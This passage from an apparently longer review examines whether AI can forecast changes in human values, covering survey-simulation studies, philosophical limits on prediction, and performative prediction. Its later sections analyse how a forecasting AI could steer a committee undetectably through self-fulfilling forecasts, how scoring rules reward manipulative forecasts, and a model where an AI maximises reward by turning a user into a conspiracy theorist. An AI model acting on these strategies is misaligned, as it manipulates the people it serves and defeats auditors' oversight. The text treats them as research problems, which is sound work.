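Predicting the effect of a message is different from predicting what people already think. Smith and colleagues (2026) tested the second ability in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, by comparing surveys answered by digital twins with real ones. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the report, adds that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

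This result and the *Nature* study's finding that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for Republican samples may both be right, although they seem to conflict. A model could misjudge how many Republicans support a policy and still correctly predict how far a message would move them.

Elections are a cleaner test because a forecaster can record a prediction before anyone knows the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested AI forecasts of 14 competitive US Senate races. The researchers created 1,000 imaginary voters per state, used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how each would vote, and finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election.

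| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average bias towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did slightly better, but 14 races are too few to be confident about the size of the gap. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Still, a current model with extensive information about past elections did not beat ordinary polling at a task that should suit it well.

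The errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, all groups for which past behaviour or party is little help in forecasting. The synthetic voters also understated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated them. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by applying the same correction to every model.

Answers to novel questions seem particularly hard to predict. In an earlier report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight described its models as badly lacking on questions that pollsters had not already asked many times. This matters for predicting how people will revise their standards, because there is usually little polling on considerations they are only starting to take seriously.

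### Forecasting attitudes years ahead

All of these tests concern what people think at roughly one point in time. Forecasting how their standards will change is harder. Ghenis (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. Ghenis gave a language model past percentages for a survey question and asked it to predict a later percentage.

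In the main test, an older OpenAI model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted answers to 16 questions in 2024 from data up to 2010. Its forecasts were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Assuming that nothing would change after 2010 gave an average error of 9.2 points. A few of the questions show where the model did well and badly:

| Share of Americans who... | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
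|---|---|---|---|
| reject the idea that women are unsuited to politics | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| say most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| oppose the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| support abortion for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| say too little is spent on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |

The model mostly predicted small changes, so it was most accurate where opinion changed little. Its predictions for abortion and spending on racial issues were each off by 14 points.

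Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right for 15 of the 16 questions, but the paper's table shows two misses. One was on the death penalty, where the model predicted that opposition would fall, but it rose. The other was on the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29 percent in both years, so there was no change to predict. Without that question, the model was right on 14 of 15.

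However, 13 of those 15 percentages went up, so anyone who had guessed that every figure would rise would have been right almost as often as the model. Similarly, adding 8 points to every 2010 figure would have given an average error of 6.1 points, slightly better than the model's 6.4. Nobody in 2010 could have known to choose 8, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it suggests that much of the model's success could come from predicting a general rise.

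The model's training data may also have included part of the answer. The data ran until September 2021, so it probably covered the first 11 of the 14 years the model was supposed to forecast, a possibility Ghenis acknowledges. Leaving figures from after 2010 out of the prompt may not stop the model from using what it learned about those years in training.

A second test avoided that problem by using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to predict survey responses collected between April and December 2024. The share of respondents who said same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" had risen from 11 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 percent for 2024, and gave a 90 percent chance that the true figure would fall between 66 and 72 percent.

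The actual figure was 54.7 percent. GPT-4o had missed the first clear reversal in more than 30 years, and its forecast was off by 14.3 points, about twice the 7.3-point error from assuming no change since 2021. Its forecast of 73 percent support for legalising marijuana was closer to the actual 68.5 percent, but the actual figure again fell outside its 90 percent interval. Across the wider set of forecasts, such intervals contained the actual figure only about 40 to 50 percent of the time, and those from standard statistical methods were no better.

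Part of the drop could come from changes in how the survey was run. Interviewers mostly questioned people face to face until 2020, then the survey mixed several methods in 2021 and moved largely online from 2022. People may answer sensitive questions more frankly online than to an interviewer. But the move online doesn't easily explain the whole drop, since the figure fell from 61 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in a later survey, and both surveys were mostly online.

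The survey published its 2022 figure in May 2023, before GPT-4o's training data ended, but the example prompt in the paper stops at 2021. A human forecaster with the 2022 figure would have seen that the rise had stalled, but could not have told from that alone that a fall was coming.

Ghenis, who hopes that developers could eventually align AI with forecasts of future values, thinks the reversal is probably short-term noise around a long upward trend. The data come from a polarised election year, and acceptance is still far higher than it was a generation ago. Ghenis may be right, but acceptance fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans. It also fell 10 points among people aged 18 to 29, as much as in any other age group. It would be too easy to count every rise as evidence for the trend and dismiss every fall as noise. GPT-4o's later forecast of 66 percent for 2030 will be a better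 test because it is already on record.

### Adding history and events

A model that knows about recent world events might find a reversal easier to forecast. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tried to provide this information. They used three rounds of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and politics. Their US data came from 2006, 2011 and 2017, and their Chinese data from 2007, 2012 and 2018.

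They sorted respondents into 23 US and 28 Chinese groups by sex, age, education and income. One group, for example, was middle-aged American women with higher education and a medium income. For each question, they treated the most common answer in a group as that group's answer.

The trajectory model learned from how answers changed between the first two rounds, then used a group's second-round answer to predict its third. The event-aware model also received information about events between rounds. For each question, the system picked the three most relevant events from a list of 595 for the United States or 1,107 for China. A language model then wrote a short analysis of how these events might have affected people's answers, which the forecaster used in making its prediction.

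Both methods scored far above a baseline model that knew only the group's demographic details and the year. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for near misses on numerical scales. These are the results for the base model that did best in each country, on questions asked in all three rounds:

| | Demographics only | With past answers | With past answers and events |
|---|---|---|---|
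| United States (GLM4-9B) | 54 | 76 | 80 |
| China (Qwen3-14B) | 60 | 71 | 82 |

The largest improvement over the baseline was about 31 points on these questions and 34 points on questions not in the training data.

These gains don't show that the models can predict change. The baseline model had no access to a group's previous answer, but the other two did. If 80 percent of the answers stayed the same between rounds, a program that copied the previous answer would score at least 80 without predicting a single change. A fair test would compare the models with such a program, as Ghenis's study does, but Pi and colleagues do not report this comparison. The improvement from adding events is more interesting, because events provide a basis for predicting a different answer from the previous one. Even so, the improvement could have come from better predictions of which answers would stay the same.

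The event-aware model was also given the events of the five years after 2011, which a forecaster in 2011 would have had to guess to predict the 2017 answers. It therefore predicts how attitudes would change given certain events, which is useful but considerably easier than having to predict the events too.

Test data could also have leaked into training. Pi and colleagues avoided this when training their forecasters by using only the first two rounds. But the underlying language models came out years after the third round, and their training data may have included reports of its results, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The baseline's low scores suggest that the models could not simply reproduce the answers when asked, though a past answer or a description of events might have helped them recall more.

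Some of the changes that the models were supposed to predict may not have been real. The US group with the largest shift, young women with a medium education and a high income, had 7 members in the second round and 18 in the third. With so few people, the most common answer can change because one more person happened to take part. In a large group, the most common answer can stay the same despite a real change in opinion. If support for a view fell from 90 to 55 percent, for example, that view would still be the most common answer.

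### Changes that averages do not show

Even a perfect forecast of public opinion might reveal little about how people revise their standards. Suppose 40 percent of a town's 100 voters support some reform. Over the next ten years, 20 opponents die and 20 young supporters reach voting age. Support rises to 60 percent although nobody has changed their mind. Alternatively, 15 people could be persuaded in each direction, leaving support unchanged even though 30 people have changed their minds. Researchers cannot separate these cases using World Values Survey data, because the survey does not follow the same individuals from one round to the next.

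We can't tell from a percentage why people changed their answers. Support for legal abortion in the General Social Survey rose from 56 percent in 2021 to 60 percent in 2024, and between those surveys the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Some people may have come to care more about a woman's freedom to decide, while others may only have learned from the news what happens when a state bans abortion.

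An organ committee is also much smaller than a national sample. If a forecaster slightly misjudges thousands of people, many of the errors cancel out in the average. In a committee of seven, two members with unusual views could decide the vote, and the life-story results suggest that current models are worst at predicting such departures from the majority. Committee members also talk to each other, while survey respondents mostly answer alone, so one member's argument could change several votes at once.

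Finally, a survey forecaster starts with a question that somebody else has written. Ghenis's model received a list of past percentages for each question and extended it. When the organ committee cared only about life years, no such list existed for the weight it gave to waiting time, because no member had raised the subject. To predict the committee's revision, an AI would have had to work out that waiting time would come up, who would argue for it and whether the others would be convinced.

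## Whether revisions of standards can be predicted in principle

Forecasters may fail to predict how people will revise their standards only because their data and models are still poor. Several philosophers have argued, however, that no amount of data or computing power would let anyone predict what people will come to value. Most of their arguments come from debates about history, free will and rational choice, so applying them to an AI watching an organ committee takes some work.

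### Insights nobody has had yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that a science of history could foretell the future of society. Popper's central argument has two premises:

1. What people know strongly affects the course of history, and their knowledge keeps growing.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict what they will come to know.

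Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that his earlier arguments had shown only that such prediction was a poor method, whereas he meant this one to refute it "for strictly logical reasons". An article in Mises Wire treats the second premise as the key step. The case for that premise is that anyone who predicts a discovery in full detail has to state it. If a physicist in 1900 had predicted Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity and written it out, the discovery would have happened in 1900.

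This also applies quite well to moral insight, as long as people are predicting their own insights. A committee member who cares only about life years might somehow know which argument will convince her next year that waiting time counts. But if she understands the argument and sees that it is good, it will convince her today. At most, she can predict that she will change her mind about something.

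Popper's argument is much weaker when the predictor knows more than the people it is predicting, because his premise limits only what a whole society can foresee about its own discoveries. A maths teacher who knows the answer can say on Monday what the class will work out on Thursday. An AI that already had the argument about waiting time could likewise predict that the committee would come across it.

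Knowing an argument early isn't enough to predict when other people will accept it. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing against criminal penalties for sex between men, and Parliament partly decriminalised it in England and Wales in 1967. Someone who read the manuscript when it was written would have known an important argument nearly two centuries before the law changed, but not whether it would ever win a majority. That depends on how ideas spread, and Popper's argument gives no special reason to think that nobody could predict this. It also doesn't apply when standards change without anyone learning anything, as when older voters die and younger ones replace them.

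Popper answered the case of the better-informed outsider in a 1950 paper on physics, which Fink reconstructs in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. Popper claimed that a predicting machine that is itself a physical object with limited resources can't fully predict its own future states, so it can't fully calculate how it will disturb the things it interacts with. The disturbance hardly matters if the machine is observing a planet, but other predictors that are studying the machine will amplify even faint signals from it. A machine that successfully predicts other predictors would therefore have to stay outside what Popper called the "society of predictors".

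An AI that advises the committee is part of that society. The members read its reports and try to guess what it will recommend next. To predict their standards a year ahead, the AI would have to predict its own reports, including the effects of anything it learns in the meantime.

Philosophers disagree about how strong this result is. Izolda Takács argues that the impossibility of self-prediction makes determinism contradict itself. Fink doubts even Popper's more modest claim, and sees no reason why a machine couldn't calculate its own influence along with everything else. Even if Popper was right, his result applies only to complete predictions. People can predict a lot about their own behaviour without knowing the full state of their brains, and an AI could probably predict roughly what its reports will contain. A hospital could also run a separate AI that watched the committee and never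 communicated with it.

### Predictions the chooser can defy

The brain scientist Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, imagined someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who knows every detail of her brain, and everything that might influence it, calculates that she will take the porridge. The observer then shows her the prediction. Reading it changes her brain, which is no longer in the state the observer used for the calculation. The observer could try to allow for the effect of reading, but that would change the prediction, which would change the effect, and so on without end.

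*On the logical indeterminacy of a free choice* (1960), MacKay's best-known version of the argument, concludes that before a person decides, there is no prediction of her decision that she would be correct to accept and mistaken to reject. A prediction offered to her becomes, in MacKay's words, "merely an invitation to choose how to act". A sneeze is different, because an observer can tell her that one is coming and she may be unable to stop it.

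This argument holds even if the brain is deterministic. MacKay accepted that, in that case, an observer with unlimited knowledge and computing power could forecast the choice accurately, as long as the observer kept the forecast from the chooser. She would still be able to prove it wrong, but only if she were told what it was.

Something can be easy to predict even if nobody can give it a true prediction of its own behaviour. For example, an engineer could build a simple lamp that stays dark when it receives the message "you will light up" and lights up when it receives the message "you will stay dark". Either prediction will be false if it is sent to the lamp. But anyone who has seen the wiring diagram can predict exactly how the lamp will respond to each message, as long as they don't send the lamp their prediction.

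Fink's main objection is that an observer might find a prediction that already takes account of its own effects. For example, if a committee member is determined to vote for patient B whatever anyone tells her, the AI can tell her that she will vote for B and the prediction will still be true. MacKay considered a related case, in which the prediction comes true if the person believes it. He replied that the person would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, since disbelief would make it false. That reply doesn't work for the determined member, because she will vote for B even if she disbelieves the prediction.

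Fink presents the claim that a powerful enough method can find such predictions only as an intuition, and in the lamp's case no such prediction exists. MacKay's conclusion therefore seems right for people who would defy a forecast, but wrong for those who would act the same after hearing it.

MacKay's argument applies to standards as well as single choices. If an AI told the committee in January that its members would start to count waiting time in December, some might ask why and start immediately, while others might resist the idea. Either reaction could make the forecast wrong. But if the members never saw the forecast, MacKay's argument would give no reason to think it less accurate. They would be protected only against forecasts they saw, and they might not control which ones those were.

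### Choices that create their own reasons

Popper and MacKay allow that there may be a fact about what a person will come to value, even if she can't know it yet. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that before some choices there is no fact about which option the person has most reason to pick.

In one of Chang's examples, someone who cares only about taste is choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie. She has tried both, and neither tastes better to her. Pie with whipped cream tastes better to her than plain pie, but still no better than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie tasted equally good, the pie with cream should taste better than the sorbet. So the sorbet and the plain pie aren't equally good, and neither is better, although she can compare them. Chang calls such options "on a par".

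No scoring system that gives each option a single number can represent this. If neither the sorbet nor the plain pie is better, they must have the same score. Pie with cream must score higher than plain pie, so it must also score higher than the sorbet, which contradicts her judgement when she tasted them. The weighted sums in the organ example have the same limitation. If patients A and B are on a par, raising A's expected gain from 14 years to 14.5 might not make A the better choice, but any positive weight on life years would raise A's score above B's. Goodman (2021) concludes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that an AI cannot learn what people value by looking for the reward function behind their behaviour, because sometimes there isn't one.

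When options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies don't favour either. Chang thinks that a person can then create a reason by committing to some feature of an option. Someone torn between law and philosophy could commit to the financial security of a legal career. Her commitment makes security a reason for her in a new way, and she may now have most reason to become a lawyer. She could also drift into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents, without committing to any feature of it.

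Goodman applies this to the choice of a standard. Designers who want a hiring algorithm to be fair to men and women can pick from more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness, and researchers have proved that some of the main ones are generally incompatible. Goodman argues that the competing definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one. An organ committee weighing life years against waiting time might be in the same position. If so, an AI could not discover the members' true view of waiting time beforehand, because they would not have formed one.

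Some philosophers reject this view. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026, *Synthese*) lists other explanations of why choices are hard. People may be ignorant of something relevant, or words like "better" may be too vague to settle the case. If ignorance is the explanation, there is a value to discover, and a well-informed AI might discover it before people do.

But even if Chang is right, the commitment itself could be predictable. Something could cause her to commit even if she has no reason to choose law until she does. Her friends may know that she grew up poor and always worries about money, and be sure that she will choose security. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts that machines can predict how people would commit. Chang also cites brain studies suggesting that people's brains work differently when they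 follow external reasons than when they choose from some internal state. If so, an observer might be able to detect a commitment as it forms.

It would be hard to detect a commitment from behaviour alone. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it again next time, just as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis, she may choose football next time, just as if she were indifferent. An essay in the New Statesman also says that watching what people do won't reveal exactly what their commitments are. The difference between a commitment and a preference could matter for long-range forecasts. Chang says that people can undo a commitment at any time if they can no longer stand behind it, whereas someone who simply likes tennis more would need to start liking it less.

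An AI might also fail to notice that a choice is hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives cannot recognise when options are incommensurable. Villiger proposes programming AI to look for warning signs, such as values that differ in kind and data that fit several explanations equally well. The proposal is only a sketch, but it suggests that the problem may come from how developers build these systems rather than from a limit on what any machine could do.

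On Chang's view, a forecast can't make the commitment. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that no machine can exercise this power on our behalf. If an AI moved patient B up the list today because it correctly predicted that the committee would commit next year to waiting time, it would be acting on a reason that the committee had not yet created.

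### Values that people have to grow into

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that ordinary rational planning fails for some choices. Under the standard method, expected utility theory, people estimate how valuable each outcome would be, multiply that by its probability, and add up the results for each option. In Villiger's account, Paul argues that people can't do this for experiences of a completely new kind. Someone who has never been a parent doesn't know what it is like, so she can't know how much she would value it. Parenthood may also change her other values. She may love parties now and prefer quiet evenings with her family later, and decision theory has no rule for which preferences should count for more.

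Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about slower changes that people work towards. A student who finds symphonies dull might take a music class in the hope of learning to love them. She can't yet appreciate the value of music as she will if the class succeeds. Callard argues that the student has a special kind of reason, which rests on a value she grasps only partly and is trying to grasp better. If she were acting only on what she already values, such as easy credits, she would have no reason to keep listening once she had passed.

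Both arguments concern what a person can know about her own future values from her own perspective. A music teacher who has taught 200 such students may be able to predict fairly well which ones will still be going to concerts in five years. Aspiration makes this prediction easier in one way, since a student who enrols in the class has shown how she hopes to change.

Villiger doubts that data about other people can fill the gap. The paper distinguishes easy choices, where a person can rank the options, from hard choices in Chang's sense and transformative choices in Paul's sense. AI can make easy choices faster and more accurate. In hard choices, it can prompt people to reflect, or write something that contains a reason they go on to adopt. In transformative choices, Villiger argues, AI can't make a rational decision possible, partly because the data needed to predict the person's values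 don't exist.

In expected utility theory, each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero point and unit size, as temperature scales do. If one parent scores parenthood at 80 and another scores it at 8, we can't tell who values it more. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because we know where water freezes (0°C and 32°F) and boils (100°C and 212°F) on both scales. To convert one person's utilities into another's, we would need two outcomes whose values we could match in the same way, and Villiger thinks there are none.

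Researchers could ask parents to rate parenthood in words instead, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". But people may understand the words differently, the steps between them may not be equal, and the value of being a parent involves more than liking it. Inferring values from behaviour doesn't help either, according to Villiger, because people who choose to become parents don't know beforehand whether it is the better option for them.

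These are good reasons to distrust an AI's calculation of how much someone would value parenthood. Predicting how her standards will change is easier. Researchers could ask 500 people to rank career, friends and family before their first child is born, and ask them again five years later. If 350 of them moved family above career, a forecaster could give a similar person roughly a 70 percent chance of doing the same. The researchers would only compare each person's later ranking with her own earlier one, so they wouldn't need a common scale.

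Villiger also raises an objection similar to the one Marchegiani makes to personalised predictors. A childless person has no past experience of being a parent, so the forecast has to rely on patterns in other people's lives. This is true, but it doesn't make the forecast inaccurate. Doctors also predict how a patient will recover from a first heart attack by looking at others who have had one.

Getting suitable data would still be difficult. Most people who have children chose to, so their experience may be a poor guide to what would happen to someone who is reluctant. Villiger notes that how parenthood changes a person also depends on which child she has. For a completely new experience, there would be no earlier cases. If forty other transplant committees had already started to count waiting time, an AI could study what persuaded them, but it would have no such record to draw on for the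 first committee to do it.

Villiger then assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI correctly predicts both the value of parenthood and how a person's other values would change. Two problems remain. She would still be a stranger to the parent she might become, and talking to a simulation of that future self would probably help no more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her. The AI also couldn't tell her how to weigh her present preferences against her future ones, since that is itself a question of values. Both problems concern what she could reasonably do with the forecast, and neither gives a reason to think that the AI couldn't make it.

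### Deliberation as a physical process

The general argument for predictability underlies Charlie Steiner's remark that a reviewing committee is itself a physical system. People deliberate with their brains and by talking to each other, and brains and conversations obey the laws of physics. Someone who knew those laws and the exact starting conditions, and could do the calculations, could therefore work out what the committee would come to value, or at least the odds if chance plays a part. The argument applies to changes of standards too, because the members use the same brains to revise a standard as to apply one.

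Fink accepts the physical picture and thinks it is compatible with free will. According to Fink, most neuroscientists believe they can describe the relevant brain processes without quantum physics, so quantum randomness is probably not a serious obstacle to prediction. Working out a person's reasons from the state of her neurons would be extremely hard, but Fink thinks an observer might one day predict her next free choice and make sense of it.

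The argument assumes an observer with no practical limits, but real forecasters have several. One is chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow until they make a forecast useless. If errors doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. It isn't clear how far human deliberation is chaotic. Even if it is, some forecasts would still be possible. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next January, but they know that January will probably be colder than July.

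The information and computation required also limit prediction. MacKay's silent observer has to know everything in the world that could influence the chooser until she decides. If she is choosing breakfast, this might mean everything in the kitchen. For a committee that changes its standard over a year, it would include every patient the members meet and every newspaper they read. Fink also mentions that there may be no way to calculate the outcome in fewer steps than the brain takes, but thinks this is unlikely to be the normal case. If it were, the only way to find out what the committee would conclude might be to run a copy of the whole process, which would count as a prediction only if the copy ran faster than the original.

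Novelty is mainly a problem for statistical forecasters, such as the AI systems that researchers have tested on surveys and elections. A detailed enough simulation of the members could produce the new consideration just as the members would. This would still be consistent with Popper's argument, because the simulated committee would have had the insight first. The physical argument gives little reason to expect a statistical forecaster to foresee a new moral idea.

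### What the arguments rule out

The table sorts the arguments by what someone might try to do and what kind of limit stands in the way.

| Attempt | Obstacle | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predict in detail an insight that nobody, including the predictor, has had | To state the insight is to have it (Popper) | Impossible |
| Give someone a forecast that will hold whatever she does in response | She may be able to make it false (MacKay) | Impossible if she would defy it |
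| Find out which of two options on a par a person has most reason to choose, before she commits | There is no such fact yet (Chang) | Impossible, if Chang is right about parity |
| Calculate how much someone would value a completely new experience | There are no suitable data or shared scale (Villiger) | Practical, and perhaps impossible without a shared scale |
| Forecast in secret how a committee's standards will change | Chaos, cost and novelty | Practical |
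| Use an accurate forecast in place of a person's own decision | She has not committed or grown into the value (Chang, Paul, Callard) | Lack of authority |

The secret forecast matters most for oversight, and the only obstacles to it are practical. They become more severe as the forecast needs more detail. An AI would face all of them in full if it had to predict the month in which the committee would start to count waiting time and the argument that would persuade it. It would be much easier to pick, from ten considerations that other hospitals already discuss, the two most likely to persuade the members, and that might be enough for someone who wanted to influence the committee.

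## When a prediction changes what it predicts

MacKay's chooser could prove a forecast wrong only if somebody showed it to her. But forecasters often publish their forecasts, and people react. If a hospital announces that 70 percent of its staff will soon want waiting time to count, some staff may join the apparent majority and others may oppose it more firmly. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described.

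Two papers from 1954 gave a more hopeful answer, arguing that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use a graph to explain why such a forecast can exist. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome it leads to, both running from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. A curve showing how people respond starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point, called a fixed point, comes true even after everyone has read it.

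The argument works only if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. The defiant lamp doesn't meet this condition because it is either lit or dark. Support among thousands of people can change in tiny steps, but support in a committee of seven changes by at least a seventh at a time, so there may be no level of support that the AI could announce correctly.

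### One accurate forecast, or several

Suppose that next year the share of staff who support counting waiting time will be 0.3 + 0.4 × the published forecast. A forecast of 0.2 would produce support of 0.38, and a forecast of 0.8 would produce 0.62. The forecast f that comes true satisfies f = 0.3 + 0.4f, so f = 0.5.

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can still approach the accurate forecast, 0.5, by publishing each year's result as the next year's forecast. Starting from 0.2, the next three forecasts would be 0.38, 0.45 and 0.48, with the distance to 0.5 shrinking by 60 percent each time. This forecaster influences the staff but has no real choice about where they end up, since only one forecast is accurate.

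Now suppose that people respond along a curve:

support = f − 1.5 × (f − 0.2) × (f − 0.5) × (f − 0.8)

The last term is zero when f is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so each of those forecasts would come true exactly. A forecaster who knows the curve can therefore influence whether most staff accept or reject the new standard by choosing which forecast to publish. An auditor who later compares the forecast with the outcome will find no error in either case. To detect the influence, she would have to find out what happens under a different forecast, perhaps by publishing different numbers in similar hospitals.

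This can happen without anyone choosing it. If the forecaster keeps republishing the latest result, her first guess, which may have been careless, determines what the staff come to support. Support will drift down towards 0.2 if she starts at 0.4, and up towards 0.8 if she starts at 0.6.

Rewarding accuracy can make things worse. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast looks bad, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each become accurate once published. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The average error would be 0.24 for a forecast of 60 percent and 0.09 for either 10 or 90 percent. An AI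 that cared only about its score would avoid 60 percent, because an event is easier to predict when its probability is close to 0 or 1, and it would not care whether its forecast made a run unlikely or likely.

### Models that change their own data

Most AI systems make many predictions about individuals instead of one public forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to these systems. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will probably default on a loan, the bank will charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

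Machine learning usually assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a function, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data people would produce if that model were in use. They distinguish two kinds of good model. A stable model is the best fit to the data people produce while it is in use, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model, given each model's own effect on the data.

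These can differ, as in their example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The chance of heads might be, say, 0.6 + 0.2 × the forecast.

| | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong, but it scores better than the correct one. By exaggerating, the forecaster makes the coin more likely to land heads and so easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the exaggeration worsens it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of getting a good score steering, and distinguish it from learning, which means predicting existing patterns well.

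Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the coin example is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate once it has been made, except possibly at complete certainty. For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the exaggeration as small as they like, but the rule becomes impractical because it makes accuracy matter far more for some probabilities than for others. With three or more possible outcomes, no standard rule can do this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that ordinary scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed rules that avoid it in a model that includes audits.

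Retraining avoids this incentive, because each new model only has to fit data that people have already produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if three conditions hold. The error measure must be smooth, it must curve upwards strongly enough around its minimum, and the data's sensitivity to changes in the model, ε, must be less than γ/β, where γ measures the curvature and β the smoothness. For the forecast of staff support, with squared error, the sensitivity is 0.4 and only has to be less than 1. If it were 1.5, each round of retraining would increase the distance from the fixed point by half. If people always did the opposite of what the model predicted, the prediction could alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

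Many real systems influence people strongly, so this condition may not hold for them. Suppose, for example, that how long people watch a video depends 10 percent on its quality and 90 percent on how prominently the platform displays it. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can still end up ranking videos by quality if the designers penalise large predictions or rescale them after each round. The model's influence feeds back into its training data, but quality shifts that data in the same direction every round, and its effect eventually dominates.

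The simplest version of this result assumes that the model influences every item equally. If it doesn't, Hardt's equations allow the ranking to change. Suppose one consideration has a quality of 3 and the model doesn't influence its ratings, while another has a quality of 2 and half of each prediction feeds back into its ratings. Without a penalty, the first consideration's rating settles at 3 and the second's at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4. A large enough penalty would restore the right order, but the designers would need to know how large. This matters for standards because an AI probably has more influence over people's views on new moral questions than over views they have held firmly for years.

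### When the AI acts and people's values move

A forecaster can only publish numbers, but an AI assistant can take a series of actions, each of which may change how the person judges the next. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation.

The starting point is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

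Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a separate one, R_θ, for each "cognitive state" θ the person can be in. They call the resulting model a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. In this model, the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods, so θ can change without the person revising their standards.

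The reward functions a person could come to have can score the same action differently. If one policy is best under all of them, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which evaluation counts.

In the paper's main example, Bob's AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them and returns to normal if it does nothing.

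| | Score when the AI does nothing | Score when it shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI tries to maximise the sum of Bob's reactions, each scored at the time he has it. The first conspiracy video scores -100, because ordinary Bob hates it. Each later one scores 100, because by then he is a conspiracist. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100 compared with 30, and over ten it is 800 compared with 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

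Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI with a long enough horizon will always do better by causing the change.

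Even accurate scores would show that Bob is better off as a conspiracist only if we could add up scores from different times and 100 points meant the same to both versions of Bob. Philosophers dispute these assumptions. Ordinary Bob could also protest by scoring the first video at −1,000,000, but conspiracist Bob could then raise his scores in return, and the two could continue indefinitely.

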